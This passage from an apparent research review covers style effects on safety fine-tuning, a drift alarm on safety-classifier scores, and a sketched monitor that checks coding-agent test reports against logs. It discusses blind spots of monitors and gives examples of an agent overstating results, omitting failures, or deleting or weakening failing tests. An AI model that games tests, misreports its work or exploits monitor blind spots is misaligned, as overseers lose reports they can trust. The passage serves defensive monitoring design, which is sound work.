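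Matching the style mattered much less on ordinary training data. On two public datasets with many kinds of requests, safety examples in mixed styles came within six percentage points of SafeStyle for all three models, and usually within two. Matching the style helps a company most when all its training data has one format.

The defence takes few resources, but it can make the model worse at the style the company wanted. Xiao and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to GPT-4o's, after correcting for length. For Qwen2.5 and Shakespearean English, fine-tuning alone raised this rate by 12.2 points, compared with 6.5 points when SafeStyle was added. The loss was much smaller in most other cases, and sometimes there was none.

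Xiao and colleagues use "style" mostly to mean the form of answer a user requests. A list would not satisfy someone who wanted a poem, so by the earlier test for requests, asking for a list and asking for a poem differ in content. The results are therefore good evidence about requested formats, but weaker evidence about a user's own tone or phrasing.

### Treating a change of style as a signal

Defenders usually try to remove the influence of style, but a sudden change in how people or agents write can also be worth investigating, because a monitor may now be receiving text unlike anything its developers tested it on.

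Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, built an alarm that needs no labels. It tracks the scores that a safety classifier gives to incoming prompts and compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set:

D = largest value over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the earlier scores were at or below 0.1 and only 60% of the recent ones are, then D is at least 0.3. The alarm sounds when D passes a threshold that Leong set using streams with no change.

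Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased. The table shows how many of these paraphrases arrived, on average, before the alarm sounded. The last column is the share of unchanged streams that set off an alarm.

| Classifier | Delay (prompts) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 28.4 | 9.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 2.0 |
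| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 3.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 8.0 |

GPT-4o refused to paraphrase some of the prompts, and its refusals ended up in the test data. Leong estimates from a sample that they made up 14–20% of the paraphrases. The classifiers may therefore have reacted partly to the language of refusal. A filter identified 9.4% of the texts as refusals, though it probably missed some. Removing those texts shortened the delay only slightly, from 38.0 to 37.8 prompts for DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard in a smaller test.

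A larger problem is that the stream switched from harmless to harmful prompts just as it switched to paraphrases. The delays measure how long the alarm takes to respond to both changes together, and a change of style alone might take much longer to detect or never set off the alarm. To isolate style, a test would have to switch from harmless prompts to paraphrases of harmless prompts. An operator interested in style could also track it directly, using counts of function words or one of the style representations described earlier instead of a classifier's safety scores.

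Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. The alarm also detects only fairly large changes. In a simulation where a new kind of text arrived at a constant low rate, that text had to make up about 20% of traffic before the alarm caught it 80% of the time, so a single oddly worded message would pass unnoticed.

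Even a correct alarm is weak evidence of intent, because a new group of customers, a software update or a popular writing assistant could all change the style of traffic. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote personal stories, 13 markers of style moved in the same directions whether the prompt asked for an improvement or just a rewrite. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. An agent's style can also drift towards that of the text around it. And a style alarm can't detect someone with a harmful aim who writes as usual. An alarm is therefore a good reason to have a person review a sample of the traffic, but a poor reason to block anyone.

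### A combined monitor for test reports

The methods can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, an operator could combine them to check the reports a coding agent writes after running a test suite. This design is a sketch and would need testing as a whole before anyone relied on it.

First, a simple program reads the test log and fills in a fixed form with the number of tests that passed, failed and did not run.

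Second, a language model restates the agent's report in the same form. The model must not see the log, because it might then fill in a number the agent left out. If the report omits something, the model enters "not stated". It also copies the sentence each entry came from, so that a reviewer can check the entry.

Third, the program compares the two forms in both directions, checking for claims that the log contradicts and for important facts in the log that the report omits. The following example assumes that 38 of 40 tests passed and two failed.

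| Agent's report | Restated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "2 of 40 tests failed." | Failed: 2 of 40 | Accept |
| "Please note that, of the forty tests in the suite, two resulted in failure." | Failed: 2 of 40 | Accept |
| "Thirty-eight tests passed." | Passed: 38. Failed: not stated | Ask the agent for the missing number |
| "All tests passed." | Passed: all. Failed: 0 | Reject |
| "Looks good, should be ready to merge." | No numbers. Opinion: probably ready | Send to a person with the log |

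The first two reports get the same result because their restatements are identical. None of the results depends on why the agent wrote what it did.

The restating model is the weakest part, but here the developers can measure its errors. They can take a few hundred logs, write a complete report of each in several styles, and count how often the restated form differs from the log. They should also include a placebo, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did, and some reports with deliberate omissions, to check whether the model fills in what is missing.

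If the agent deletes a failing test or weakens it until it passes, the log will still correctly show that every remaining test passed. The operator therefore also needs a record of changes to the test files, and the program should send any such change to a person.

Finally, a style alarm runs on the original reports, since restating them removes the changes in style it is meant to detect. It compares sentence length, function words and hedges in the latest 100 reports with those in earlier reports by the same version of the agent. At 50 reports a day, collecting 100 new reports would take two days, so the alarm can't protect against a single bad one. When the alarm goes off, the log check continues as before, and a person compares some recent reports with their restatements. If the restating model is misreading the agent's new phrasing, the developers can add that phrasing to their tests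 and fix the restating model. After a planned update to the agent, they should expect its style to change and collect a new set of reports for comparison.
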